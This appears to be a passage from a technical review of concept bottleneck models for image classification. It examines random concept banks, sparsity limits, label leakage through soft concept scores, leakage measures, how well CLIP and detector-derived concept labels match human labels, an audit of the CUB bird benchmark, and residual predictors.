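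The model with random strings still classifies about 60% of the images correctly, down 25 points from about 85%, where guessing would give 1%. None of that accuracy can come from the meaning of the strings. The non-linear models in this comparison were also distilled from the linear probe, and Tapli and colleagues leave open how much such models leak.

### Accuracy with five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues instead conclude from their theorem that, if a large enough random bank can match any linear probe, a fair test of the concepts must limit how many of them the label predictor uses. They measure this by the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. A model with 200 classes and 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5, whether its bank holds 50 concepts or 5,000. To reach a chosen NEC, they fit the label predictor at several penalty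 strengths, take the version whose NEC is closest, and set the smallest remaining weights to zero until the count is exact. They recommend reporting accuracy at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily check five concepts.

The table gives this accuracy, in per cent, for banks built on the same CLIP ResNet-50. VLG-CBM is the paper's own method, which trains the concept scores on labels from an object detector. The random banks hold 1,024 vectors for the two CIFAR datasets, 4,096 for ImageNet and 512 for CUB.

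| Bank | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 |
| Learned search (Yan and colleagues) | 53.72 | 14.64 | 3.77 | 3.63 |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 |

With so few concepts per class, the random bank is much less accurate on most datasets. Label-free CBM beats it by 16.5 points on CIFAR-10, 27 on CIFAR-100 and 35 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gap shrinks to 8 points when accuracy is averaged over NEC values from 5 to 30, and Srivastava and colleagues found that random vectors come close to the best accuracy once the NEC is large enough. The claim that the choice of bank has little effect on a linear model's accuracy is therefore much weaker when the label predictor is sparse.

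The random bank's 67.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. An NEC of 5 limits each class to five directions, but the label predictor can use a different five of the 1,024 for each class. Training selects these directions using the labels, so they are not a random sample of the bank.

The same freedom explains why the learned search does worse than random vectors. Its label predictor is dense, meaning every class uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 limits it to five concepts for the whole dataset. It has to separate 200 bird species or 1,000 ImageNet classes with only five scores, while the other methods can choose up to five concepts separately for each class. This result is weak evidence about the quality of the attributes that the search finds, and Yan and colleagues never proposed a bank that small for so many classes.

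LaBo has no built-in way to control its NEC either, so Srivastava and colleagues fitted a new sparse layer to its scores. This may understate what a version of LaBo designed for sparse use could achieve.

They also checked whether it is enough to show a user the five largest weights of a model trained without such a limit. On CUB, they deleted all but those five for each class and counted how many predictions changed:

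- 49.2% for Label-free CBM
- 81.4% for LaBo
- 98.3% for the learned search
- 0.1% for VLG-CBM, which they had already trained with an NEC of 5

An explanation that lists only the top five concepts therefore omits much of what determines the first three models' predictions. The last figure was nearly guaranteed, because there was hardly anything left to delete.

### When random directions beat named concepts

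A random bank can still reach high accuracy when the NEC is limited. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison on CUB with the ResNet-18 trained on the same bird species. At an NEC of 5, random vectors reached 68.91%, compared with 53.51% for Label-free CBM and 75.79% for VLG-CBM. The network without a bottleneck reaches 76.70%, so a few random directions per species scored less than eight points below it. Random vectors also beat Label-free CBM when averaged over NEC values from 5 to 30, by 73.44% to 69.11%.

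Random words can match chosen concepts most likely because the backbone was already trained on the 200 species. That training groups each species' images tightly, so many directions, including random ones, can distinguish a species from the others. Label-free CBM's concept vectors have to imitate CLIP's scores for phrases about birds. Many of those phrases are similar and CLIP scores them poorly, so the vectors may well point in less useful directions than random ones.

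Training on the classes cannot fully explain why random words can match chosen concepts. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, random vectors reach only 41.49% accuracy on ImageNet at an NEC of 5, compared with 60.30% for Label-free CBM and 73.15% for VLG-CBM. One difference from a 200-class dataset is that five directions have to separate each class from 999 others instead of 199.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the limit controls leakage, because random banks have low accuracy at an NEC of 5. The bird result is an exception. An accuracy of 70% from five concepts per class would be good evidence for the concepts if the backbone were CLIP's ResNet-50, but almost no evidence if the backbone had been trained on the birds. The random baseline therefore has to use the same backbone as the model under test.

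A low NEC also does not rule out label information that enters while the scores are being trained. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced VLG-CBM's concept names with meaningless text but kept each concept assigned to its original class. In the published examples, the model still classified images correctly from only one or two concepts. VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the classes that concept was listed for, so the concept's training labels can reveal the class even if its name is meaningless. In the extreme case, a bank with one concept per class and scores that detect the class would have an NEC of 1 and high accuracy.

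### Random words in prompts

A different result about random words, easily confused with these, concerns CLIP's classification from class names alone, which uses no training images and no label predictor. An earlier method, DCLIP, adds descriptions from GPT-3 to each class name, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", and averages the image's similarity to all the descriptions of a class. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced WaffleCLIP, which replaces the descriptions with random words and characters, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m".

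Across eight datasets, average accuracy was 57.34% with plain class names, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with random text. The descriptions beat random text by 0.2 points with a larger CLIP model and by 0.6 points with a ResNet-50.

Here every prompt contains the class name, which supplies nearly all the information. The random text only varies the wording around it, and averaging over these wordings helps for the same reason as averaging over prompt templates. A random concept bank, by contrast, contains no class names. Each random word contributes a separate score, and the label predictor learns from labelled images how to use these scores.

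Several of Roth and colleagues' tests support the averaging explanation:

- When they used only the best-matching GPT-3 description of each class instead of the average, accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain class names. If CLIP had relied on the content of the descriptions, the best match should have worked at least as well.
- When they gave every class the same random selection of GPT-3 descriptions, average accuracy over the eight datasets fell by only 0.4 points.
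- When they added random noise directly to the class embeddings, there was no gain. This is as expected, because averaging symmetrical noise around a vector returns the same vector. Rewording the prompt can shift the average to a better place.

Meaning still matters in this setting. Swapping whole lists of descriptions between classes cut accuracy from 58.56% to 55.03%, so systematically wrong descriptions do hurt. Naming the general topic also helped, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle". On satellite images, where class names such as "industrial" are vague, naming the topic raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86% without any random text.

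WaffleCLIP's results are therefore evidence that descriptions written by a language model may help because of averaging. They do not support the claim that random words make a good concept bank, and the theorem about random vectors does not explain them.

### Leakage and soft scores

A bank of random strings that identifies ImageNet classes is a pure case of leakage, since the names account for none of its accuracy. Researchers had described leakage before anyone built banks from text. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A classifier given those true values could only guess and would be right half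 the time, but one given the predicted probabilities of the two concepts was right 69% of the time.

The concept predictor had never used the odd–even labels, so it was not trained to pass on that information. The scores carried it anyway because they were soft, meaning numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. A soft score reflects how far an image lies from a boundary, such as the one between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may lie closer to that boundary than a 0 does, in which case their scores differ. Two scores give the image's position along two directions, and the second classifier can use that position to predict whatever correlates with it.

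Random concepts have the same effect. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as being on one side of a boundary. They trained a network to predict these concepts for images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table shows the percentage accuracy in telling odd digits from even ones. Hard concepts are the true yes-or-no values, and soft concepts are the predicted probabilities.

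| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76 | 59.16 |
| 2 | 65.31 | 71.57 |
| 5 | 72.19 | 80.62 |
| 10 | 73.29 | 82.69 |
| 50 | 78.18 | 89.68 |
| 100 | 78.27 | 92.39 |

A classifier that uses the pixels directly reaches 99% accuracy. Accuracy with soft scores approaches this as the number of scores grows, a behaviour that Srivastava and colleagues later proved for the linear case. Accuracy with hard values levels off at about 78%, which is still much better than guessing, because knowing which side of many boundaries an image lies on narrows down its position.

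Rounding the scores to yes or no therefore reduces leakage but does not always remove it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding removed leakage on two artificial datasets whose concepts held no information about the labels. Accuracy was high with soft scores but fell to about 50% with hard ones. The difference is that Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts, though meaningless, were not independent of the labels.

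Leakage can also make predicted concepts more useful than true ones. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, three concepts divided artificial data points into groups. A model predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy from the true concept values and 95.9% from the predicted scores. Passing the scores through a sigmoid, which squeezes them between 0 and 1, lowered the accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%. The concepts and task hadn't changed, so accuracy depends partly on how the network outputs its concept scores.

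All the scores in a text-derived bank are soft, since they are dot products. They leak for the same reason the digit scores do, even if nobody trains the bank on the task.

### Measuring leakage

More recent work defines leakage in terms of information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write c for the true values of all the concepts, ĉ for the predicted scores and y for the label. Their measure is

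I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts. The second is the uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. If the scores add no information about the label, the two terms are equal and leakage is zero.

In the digit example, the true concepts never vary, so they leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even. A prediction from the scores that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits, so the scores leak at least 0.11 bits.

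To estimate the two terms, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the concepts and the scores, then compare their average log losses. They tested this on artificial data where they could set how much extra information the scores carried. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the real leakage fell, most reliably with XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be, so small values are uncertain.

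*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two measures that apply to one concept at a time. Task leakage occurs when a concept's score carries more information about the label than the concept's true value does, and inter-concept leakage occurs when the score carries more information about another concept than the true value does. These measures can give different results from Makonnen and colleagues' measure. If the "curved beak" score also responds to long legs, and "long legs" is in the bank too, the score can show both kinds of leakage. But I(y; ĉ | c) can still be zero, because the true concepts already contain everything the score reveals.

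A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed average task and inter-concept leakage for four kinds of concept-based model, with one training run each. One of them, ECBM, scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, far below the standard CBM's 0.0523 and 0.0124. This is because ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't have to carry extra information.

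All of these measures require the true value of every concept for every image, and text-derived banks are built to avoid collecting those values. Leakage in a random bank can be measured without these values, because its names carry no information about the images and all of its accuracy above guessing is therefore leakage. This makes a random bank of the same size, with the same backbone and the same NEC, a practical baseline for a bank with real names, though an imperfect one, since a named bank that beats it may still leak.

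*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to the training objective. In information-theoretic terms, a representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about that concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training a score to predict its concept rewards sufficiency but does not penalise the score for carrying other information, so there is no reason to expect the score to be minimal.

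Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, whereas most of this literature treats it as a fault to eliminate. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that used only the information its concepts name would be inaccurate. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", something else has to carry the information that identifies reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it fills such gaps without preventing concept corrections from improving the prediction, and argues that suitable training can achieve both.

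That is a reasonable defence of leaky models as classifiers that people can correct. Even on this defence, a user cannot fully reconstruct how such a model reached its decision from its concept scores, although Espinosa Zarlenga points out that an incomplete concept list prevents this even without leakage. Benign leakage also distorts the comparison of concept banks as much as any other kind, because the accuracy it adds does not come from the concept names.

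## Whether the scores mean what the concept names say

A concept vector can help predict the label without detecting the concept it is named after. Suppose the "curved beak" score is high for every photograph of a curlew, including those in which grass hides the beak. The label predictor can still use the score to separate curlews from other birds, but the score misleads a birdwatcher who takes it as evidence about the beak. Correcting the score by hand may not help. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the label predictor learns what a score means from the model's own scores. If "curved beak" has come to mean "looks like a curlew", a value that someone enters after inspecting the beak means something different from the values the predictor was fitted to.

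Accuracy on class labels cannot show whether a concept score measures what its name says. Checking this requires human labels for the concepts themselves, or a test such as hiding a bird's beak to see whether the beak score falls.

### CLIP's scores against human labels

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP's scores with human labels on three datasets: CUB, RIVAL10 and AwA2 (animal photographs). They also trained a linear label predictor on the same scores. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after their proposed remedy.

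| Dataset | Concepts | Labels, CLIP | Concepts, CLIP | Labels, remedy | Concepts, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 312 | 75.84 | 24.43 | 81.45 | 63.53 |
| RIVAL10 | 18 | 95.63 | 58.85 | 98.47 | 77.48 |
| AwA2 | 85 | 90.14 | 49.02 | 93.20 | 81.13 |

On CUB, the label predictor predicts the right species for three quarters of the images from concept scores that are right about a quarter of the time (24.43%). That figure needs careful interpretation, because random guessing would get half of all yes-or-no labels right. Either the cut-off between "present" and "absent" is a poor fit for CLIP's scores, or the measure is stricter, for example counting only whether the true concepts rank highest. In both cases, the results on the three datasets are hard to compare.

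On CUB, CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other body parts, so a mostly yellow bird can score high on "yellow crown" and "yellow wing" even if its crown and wings are a different colour. These scores still help identify the species because the main colour is a good clue.

The remedy keeps CLIP's text-derived scores and adds a learned correction:

s = Cz + Pz̄

Here z̄ is the average of the embeddings that CLIP's image encoder computes for the separate patches of the image, and P is a matrix with one row per concept. Training combines three losses:

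- The concept loss compares the scores with human labels, which only a few images per class have.
- The contrastive loss has the same form as CLIP's, but compares lists of concept scores. It is small when two images of the same class have similar scores and images of different classes do not.
- The usual classification loss trains the label predictor.

The contrastive loss spreads the few human labels to the unlabelled images. It also rewards giving every curlew the same "curved beak" score, including the curlew in the grass. When every image in a class has the same test labels, as in AwA2, a model can raise its concept accuracy just by recognising the class. The large gains in the table are therefore weaker evidence of better perception than they seem.

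### Foundation models as annotators

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a pretrained model replaces the human annotator. They gave every method the same expert-written concept list, so differences between methods could not come from the lists. The datasets were CUB, with 112 concepts; CelebA, which has celebrity photographs, with 39 concepts and gender as the label; and Shapes3d, which has computer-generated scenes, with 42 concepts such as "red wall" and a label for whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object.

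They first checked the annotations. In the table, the first number is precision (the share of reported concepts that are present) and the second is recall (the share of present concepts that the model reports). Grounding DINO is an object detector that accepts free text, and LLaVA is a language model that answers questions about images.

| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
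| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Every Shapes3d image has five of the 42 concepts (a floor, wall and object colour, a size and a shape), so marking concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.12. LLaVA does no better, even though colours and simple shapes are common concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images differ too much from the models' training data.

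They then trained complete CBMs, including one baseline on the human labels and another on LLaVA's answers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, first for the labels and then for the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM, LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
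| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On CUB, Label-free CBM predicts species about as well as the model trained on human labels, but its concept scores are far worse. On CelebA, it predicts the label better than that model does. The first two rows give the fairest comparison because those models share an architecture. Replacing the human labels with LLaVA's leaves label prediction unchanged on CelebA and lowers it by only 0.03 on CUB, but the concept score on CUB drops by more than half.

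Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5, yet most of the scores are well below that. If the description is right, many of them mean that a model tends to rank images without the concept above images with it. The values look more like areas under a precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives the share of images that have the concept. The ranking of the models is informative under either reading, but a value such as 0.25 doesn't necessarily mean "worse than chance".

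To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They train one classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted scores of the same concepts. If the scores predict the label better, they must contain information about it that the true values do not. The measure averages this advantage over all ℓ, counting negative values as zero, and rescales it to a maximum of 1.

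On CelebA, leakage was 0.41 for the model with human labels, 0.53 for Label-free CBM, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for the model with LLaVA's labels. The last figure may be so high because the prompt to LLaVA began by stating the image's class, so its answer about a moustache could depend on the stated gender.

On CUB, no model exceeded 0.10, probably because of the labels. If the true concept values are the same for every image of a species, a classifier can identify the species from those values, and predicted scores have almost no room to do better.

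Two further measures test whether a score carries information about other concepts. Both use random forests trained to predict the true concepts from the learned scores. Disentanglement is 1 if each score is informative about a single concept and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. The impurity measure detects relations among the scores that don't exist among the true concepts. The model with human labels was best on both measures on every dataset. On CelebA, its disentanglement was 0.74, compared with 0.21 to 0.39 for the other models.

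### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, does not use CLIP's scores as training targets. It builds a labelled dataset in five steps:

1. A language model lists visual features for each class, as in Label-free CBM.
2. For each training image, Grounding DINO receives the phrases listed for the image's own class. It returns bounding boxes, each with a phrase and a confidence value.
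3. The method discards boxes with a confidence below 0.15.
4. It deletes every phrase that no longer has a box in any image.
5. Each image gets a 1 for the phrases that still have a box in it and a 0 for all others. A concept layer on top of the backbone learns to predict these labels.

The boxes also provide extra training images. The method sometimes crops an image to one box and keeps only that box's phrase as the label. On CUB, with five concepts per class, this raised accuracy from 75.73% to 75.83% at best, and cropping every image lowered it to 72.29%. The finished model does not restrict the "curved beak" score to the beak region.

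Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector on CUB and found a precision of 0.716 and a recall of 0.969. They consider the false detections harmless, but the effect of the confidence threshold casts doubt on this. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 0.993 to 0.871 and left precision at about 0.71. If correct boxes had higher confidence scores than wrong ones, precision should have risen. The detector seems to accept nearly every concept it is given, and the threshold then removes correct and wrong boxes at about the same rate.

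Debole and colleagues report a much higher precision, 0.97, for the same detector on the same birds, possibly because they compared its output with labels assigned to whole species. A detector that receives only the attributes of a bird's species will almost always match those labels, even when the part it reports is out of sight.

Asking only about an image's own class also creates false negatives. If the language model lists "curved beak" for the curlew but not for the ibis, all ibis photographs become examples of birds without curved beaks. Both birds have curved beaks, so the concept layer has to learn some other difference between them.

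The fourth step is supposed to remove concepts that are not visible, but Debole and colleagues found "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse" in VLG-CBM's filtered list for CUB. The detector must have drawn a sufficiently confident box for each in at least one bird photograph.

Other concepts, such as the contextual and relational ones Tapli and colleagues have in mind, may be visible but have no bounding box. For example, "asymmetrical" describes a whole lesion, and "smaller than the birds around it" compares one bird with others.

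People slightly prefer the resulting explanations. Srivastava and colleagues showed crowd workers two explanations of a decision, one from VLG-CBM and one from another model, each listing the five concepts that contributed most. On a scale where 3 means equally reasonable and 5 means VLG-CBM's explanation is much better, the average was 3.33 against Label-free CBM and 3.38 against the learned search of Yan and colleagues. Workers could still find an explanation of a curlew reasonable if it included a beak that the photograph doesn't show.

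### An audit of the bird benchmark

Saralajew and colleagues investigated where the accuracy on CUB comes from. They studied models trained on CUB's own annotations, so neither CLIP nor a language model can have caused any faults they found.

Part of the problem lies in the annotations. CUB's voted labels agree with its per-image labels 82% of the time. This rises to only 84% when counting just the labels that annotators were sure of, so careless guesses are not the main cause of the mismatch. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that is marked absent in the voted labels, for example because only the males of a species have it. In the rest, the voted labels include a concept that the annotator did not see.

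A model whose predictions exactly matched what each annotator saw would therefore score about 82% against the voted labels. Published models often score around 95%, which they can only do by predicting the traits typical of the species, whether or not those traits are visible in the image.

The per-image labels also carry limited information about the species. The best of three kinds of classifier predicted species from these labels with 37.5% accuracy, while CBMs commonly exceed 70%.

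To find the source of the difference, Saralajew and colleagues built one model and varied its parts. The model first predicts concepts, and a linear classifier trained afterwards on the frozen concept scores then predicts the species. This measures how much species information the scores contain. The amount of the image that each feature covers mattered most. In a ResNet-50, a feature can depend on most or all of the image, while in a BagNet, a similar network, each feature depends on only one small square. The table gives results in per cent for models trained on the voted labels.

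| Backbone | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Using 33-pixel squares instead of the whole image lowers concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. Much of the species information in the ResNet's scores must therefore come from outside any single small region, even though a beak or crown usually fits into one. Training BagNet-33 on concepts and species together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

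The length of an image's embedding can also carry information into the concept scores. In a standard CBM that scores concepts by dot products, lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores and angles for 0.3%. An image with a long embedding activates many concepts at once. When Saralajew and colleagues scaled both the embeddings and the concept vectors to length one, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. CLIP's embeddings already have length one, so their length carries no information. With a ResNet backbone, scaling only the concept vectors to length one does not solve the problem, because the image embeddings still differ in length.

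The 43% from BagNet-33 is close to the 37.5% from the true labels, and Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores now carry about as much information as the annotations. Even if they do, the scores often don't describe the body part that the concept names. Each BagNet score comes from one known square of the image, so they could check whether that square lay near the right part. It did in 80% of cases for concepts about the head, 18% for the body and 1% for the tail. The model mostly scored concepts about bodies, wings and tails from the head, which is the best guide to the species. Training on per-image labels gave more even results for the head (59%) and body (46%), but the tail reached only 8%.

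The audit also tested whether a concept's score falls when the visual evidence for it is removed. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part the concept refers to and, for comparison, a random area or an unrelated part. They tested BagNet-33 and a concept embedding model (CEM), a popular CBM variant that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score.

| | BagNet-33 | CEM |
|---|---|---|
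| Range of the scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fall when the right part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Fall when a random area is blurred | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Fall when an unrelated part is blurred | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Predictions that change when the right part is blurred | 29.1% | 19.4% |

CEM's scores hardly change when a body part is blurred, and they change almost as much for a part the concept doesn't describe as for the part it does. Yet blurring changes the predicted species in a fifth of cases, and a user who inspected the scores would see no reason for the change. BagNet-33's scores do respond to blurring, but mostly when the head is blurred, which lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by 0.135.

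When Jeon and colleagues deleted the image region that a concept refers to, the concept's score kept 87% to 90% of its value. Their models were not built from text, but Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar result for Label-free CBMs.

The audit has several weaknesses, most of which Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge. A single crowd worker labelled each image, so the 37.5% is a rough reference, not a ceiling. Yes-or-no labels also discard differences of degree that a model may legitimately use, such as how strongly a beak curves. Replacing a ResNet with a BagNet changes more than the image area each feature depends on, and the smaller squares also made the concept predictions worse. The audit covers one dataset and tests a condition for successful corrections, not the corrections themselves.

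Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of benign leakage also applies here, since 112 attributes do not fully describe 200 species. Saralajew and colleagues accept this and do not want to remove every extra source of accuracy, but they demand that researchers identify the source before crediting the concepts. By that standard, a "wing colour" score based on the bird's head is hard to defend as benign, because a user who inspects the wing is checking the wrong evidence.

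### Judging a concept set by its corrections

If a user can correct the scores, the effect of the corrections is another way to judge the concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind. Ordinary concept accuracy would not distinguish the paper's models, because on CUB it ranged only from 95.0% to 96.2% across 21 versions, while species accuracy ranged from 63.9% to 77.8%.

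Let I(i) be the label accuracy after someone has replaced the scores of i randomly chosen groups of concepts with their true values. With n groups in total, the measure is the average

(1/n) Σ I(i)

for i from 1 to n. It is high if accuracy starts high or rises quickly with the first few corrections. A second version averages the gains I(i) − I(i − 1). All the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

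(I(n) − I(0)) / n

so this version ignores the shape of the curve and favours models that start badly.

Galliamov and colleagues compared a standard jointly trained CBM with two versions that add a penalty. The penalty limits how much information the concept scores carry about the image, while the rest of the training preserves what they carry about the label. One version uses a bound on the information about the image, and the other estimates it directly. They tested both versions by replacing some concepts with random ones. The table gives the first measure on CUB.

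| Corrupted concepts | Standard CBM | Penalty, bound | Penalty, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| 8 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 60.1 |
| 16 | 50.7 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| 32 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 51.2 |
| 64 | 32.1 | 30.5 | 29.3 |

The measure falls as the concept set gets worse, and it falls further for the penalised models, so Galliamov and colleagues recommend these models for comparing concept sets. But the measure is not very sensitive. Corrupting four concepts lowers it by only slightly more than one point, and the second column drops by eleven points at eight corrupted concepts before recovering at sixteen, so small differences may be noise. The second version of the measure is erratic, and for the model with the bound it was highest when 64 concepts were random.

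Random concepts are also easy to detect. The test does not include harder cases, such as a "curved beak" score that tracks the species, which is systematically wrong but still useful for predicting the species. On CUB, the corrections usually come from the voted labels, which give each species its own fixed list of values. Entering the whole list practically gives the model the species, so the curve can rise steeply whatever the scores meant beforehand. Like the leakage measures, this measure needs true concept values.

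### Specialist domains

In medicine, users are especially likely to act on a single concept's score, and the concept names are rarer in ordinary captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues doubt that CLIP represents "blue-whitish veil" well. The rarity of such terms makes this plausible, but direct measurements for this one are hard to find.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on medical images and texts solves this problem. Selvaraj and colleagues tested PLIP, a version of CLIP trained on pathology images, on the white blood cell attributes that pathologists use. With specialist training alone, its accuracy was 42.56%, well below the 66.11% of a network without a bottleneck. Their method raised it to 64.19% with the help of some human labels.

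*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) used BiomedCLIP, a CLIP model for biomedicine, to locate concepts in HAM10000 images of skin lesions. The method tended to place concepts at the edge of the lesion rather than inside it, which suggests it mislocates a blue-whitish veil, an area within the lesion. Deleting the concepts also affected the classifier less than it did for photographs of the retina, although the method still did better than two alternatives on this test.

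*Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) gives an example from Derm7pt, the dataset with the dermatologists' signs. The task was to find the right description of one lesion, a seborrheic keratosis with hairpin-shaped blood vessels, in a test set of 1,011 entries. ConceptCLIP, a medical model, ranked it first, while another, UniMed-CLIP, ranked it 391st. After further training on eye scans, ConceptCLIP ranked it 35th and UniMed-CLIP 42nd. The example shows that medical models can differ widely in how well they match such terms to images, and that training on unrelated images can change how well they do so, but one hand-picked lesion cannot establish which model is better.

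Another approach replaces the bare term with a fuller description. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), a vision-language model writes a definition of each sign for each image. For a blue-whitish veil, the model distinguishes a small patch, a large continuous area and several separate areas. These descriptions use everyday words, which a text encoder is more likely to represent well. But the prompt already includes each concept's value for the image, so someone has to decide whether the veil is there before the model describes it.

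## Completing a bank that lacks needed concepts

A user who knows which concept is missing from a text-derived bank can add it with one pass through the text encoder. More often, the user knows only that the CBM is less accurate than a linear probe, not which concepts to add. Some repairs let part of the prediction bypass the concepts, while others find the missing directions first and name them afterwards.

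### A residual predictor on the raw embedding

The repair that Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose, Post-hoc CBM-h (the h stands for hybrid), adds a second linear layer. They train the label predictor as usual, freeze it, and then fit the new layer to the embedding itself, so that the two together predict the label:

WCz + b + Qz + q

This stage changes only Q and q, so the concept weights in W stay the same. The table gives accuracy, except for the skin lesions in ISIC, where it gives the area under the ROC curve.

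| Task | Bank | Concepts only | With residual | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 from images | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 from images | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.701 |
| CIFAR-100 | 527 from text | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.701 |
| CUB | 112 from images | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| ISIC | 8 from images | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 |

The recovery is unsurprising because the two layers add up to one linear classifier with weights WC + Q. If V is the weight matrix of the linear probe, setting Q = V − WC reproduces the probe for any C. A bank of random strings could be completed in the same way, so the hybrid model's accuracy is not evidence about its concepts.

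With the residual added, W no longer explains the whole decision. On CIFAR-100 with the image-derived bank, the residual raises accuracy by 16 points, so it must change the predicted class of at least 16% of the test images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that it changes the prediction only where the concepts alone gave the wrong label, and a user can drop it to see what the concepts would have predicted. But they warn that the residual may dominate the prediction when the bank is insufficient, which is when someone would want to use it.

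A residual can also make the model harder to edit. In one experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on data with a misleading association. For example, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but no test photograph of a table did. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining positive weights to compensate. Averaged over ten such cases, the edit raised accuracy by 0.093 without the residual and by 0.058 with it. The residual had presumably learned the same association directly from the embedding, and setting the concept's weight to zero doesn't change the residual.

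Their user study found a much smaller difference. Thirty machine learning practitioners saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and chose which to remove, without knowing what the misleading association was. Their edits raised accuracy by 0.099 without the residual and 0.094 with it, and the edited hybrid was more accurate (0.736 against 0.719). This study used a text-derived bank and a CLIP backbone, while the first experiment used image-derived concepts and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. If the text bank was more complete, it left less for the residual to learn, which would explain why the edits worked almost as well with the residual as without it.

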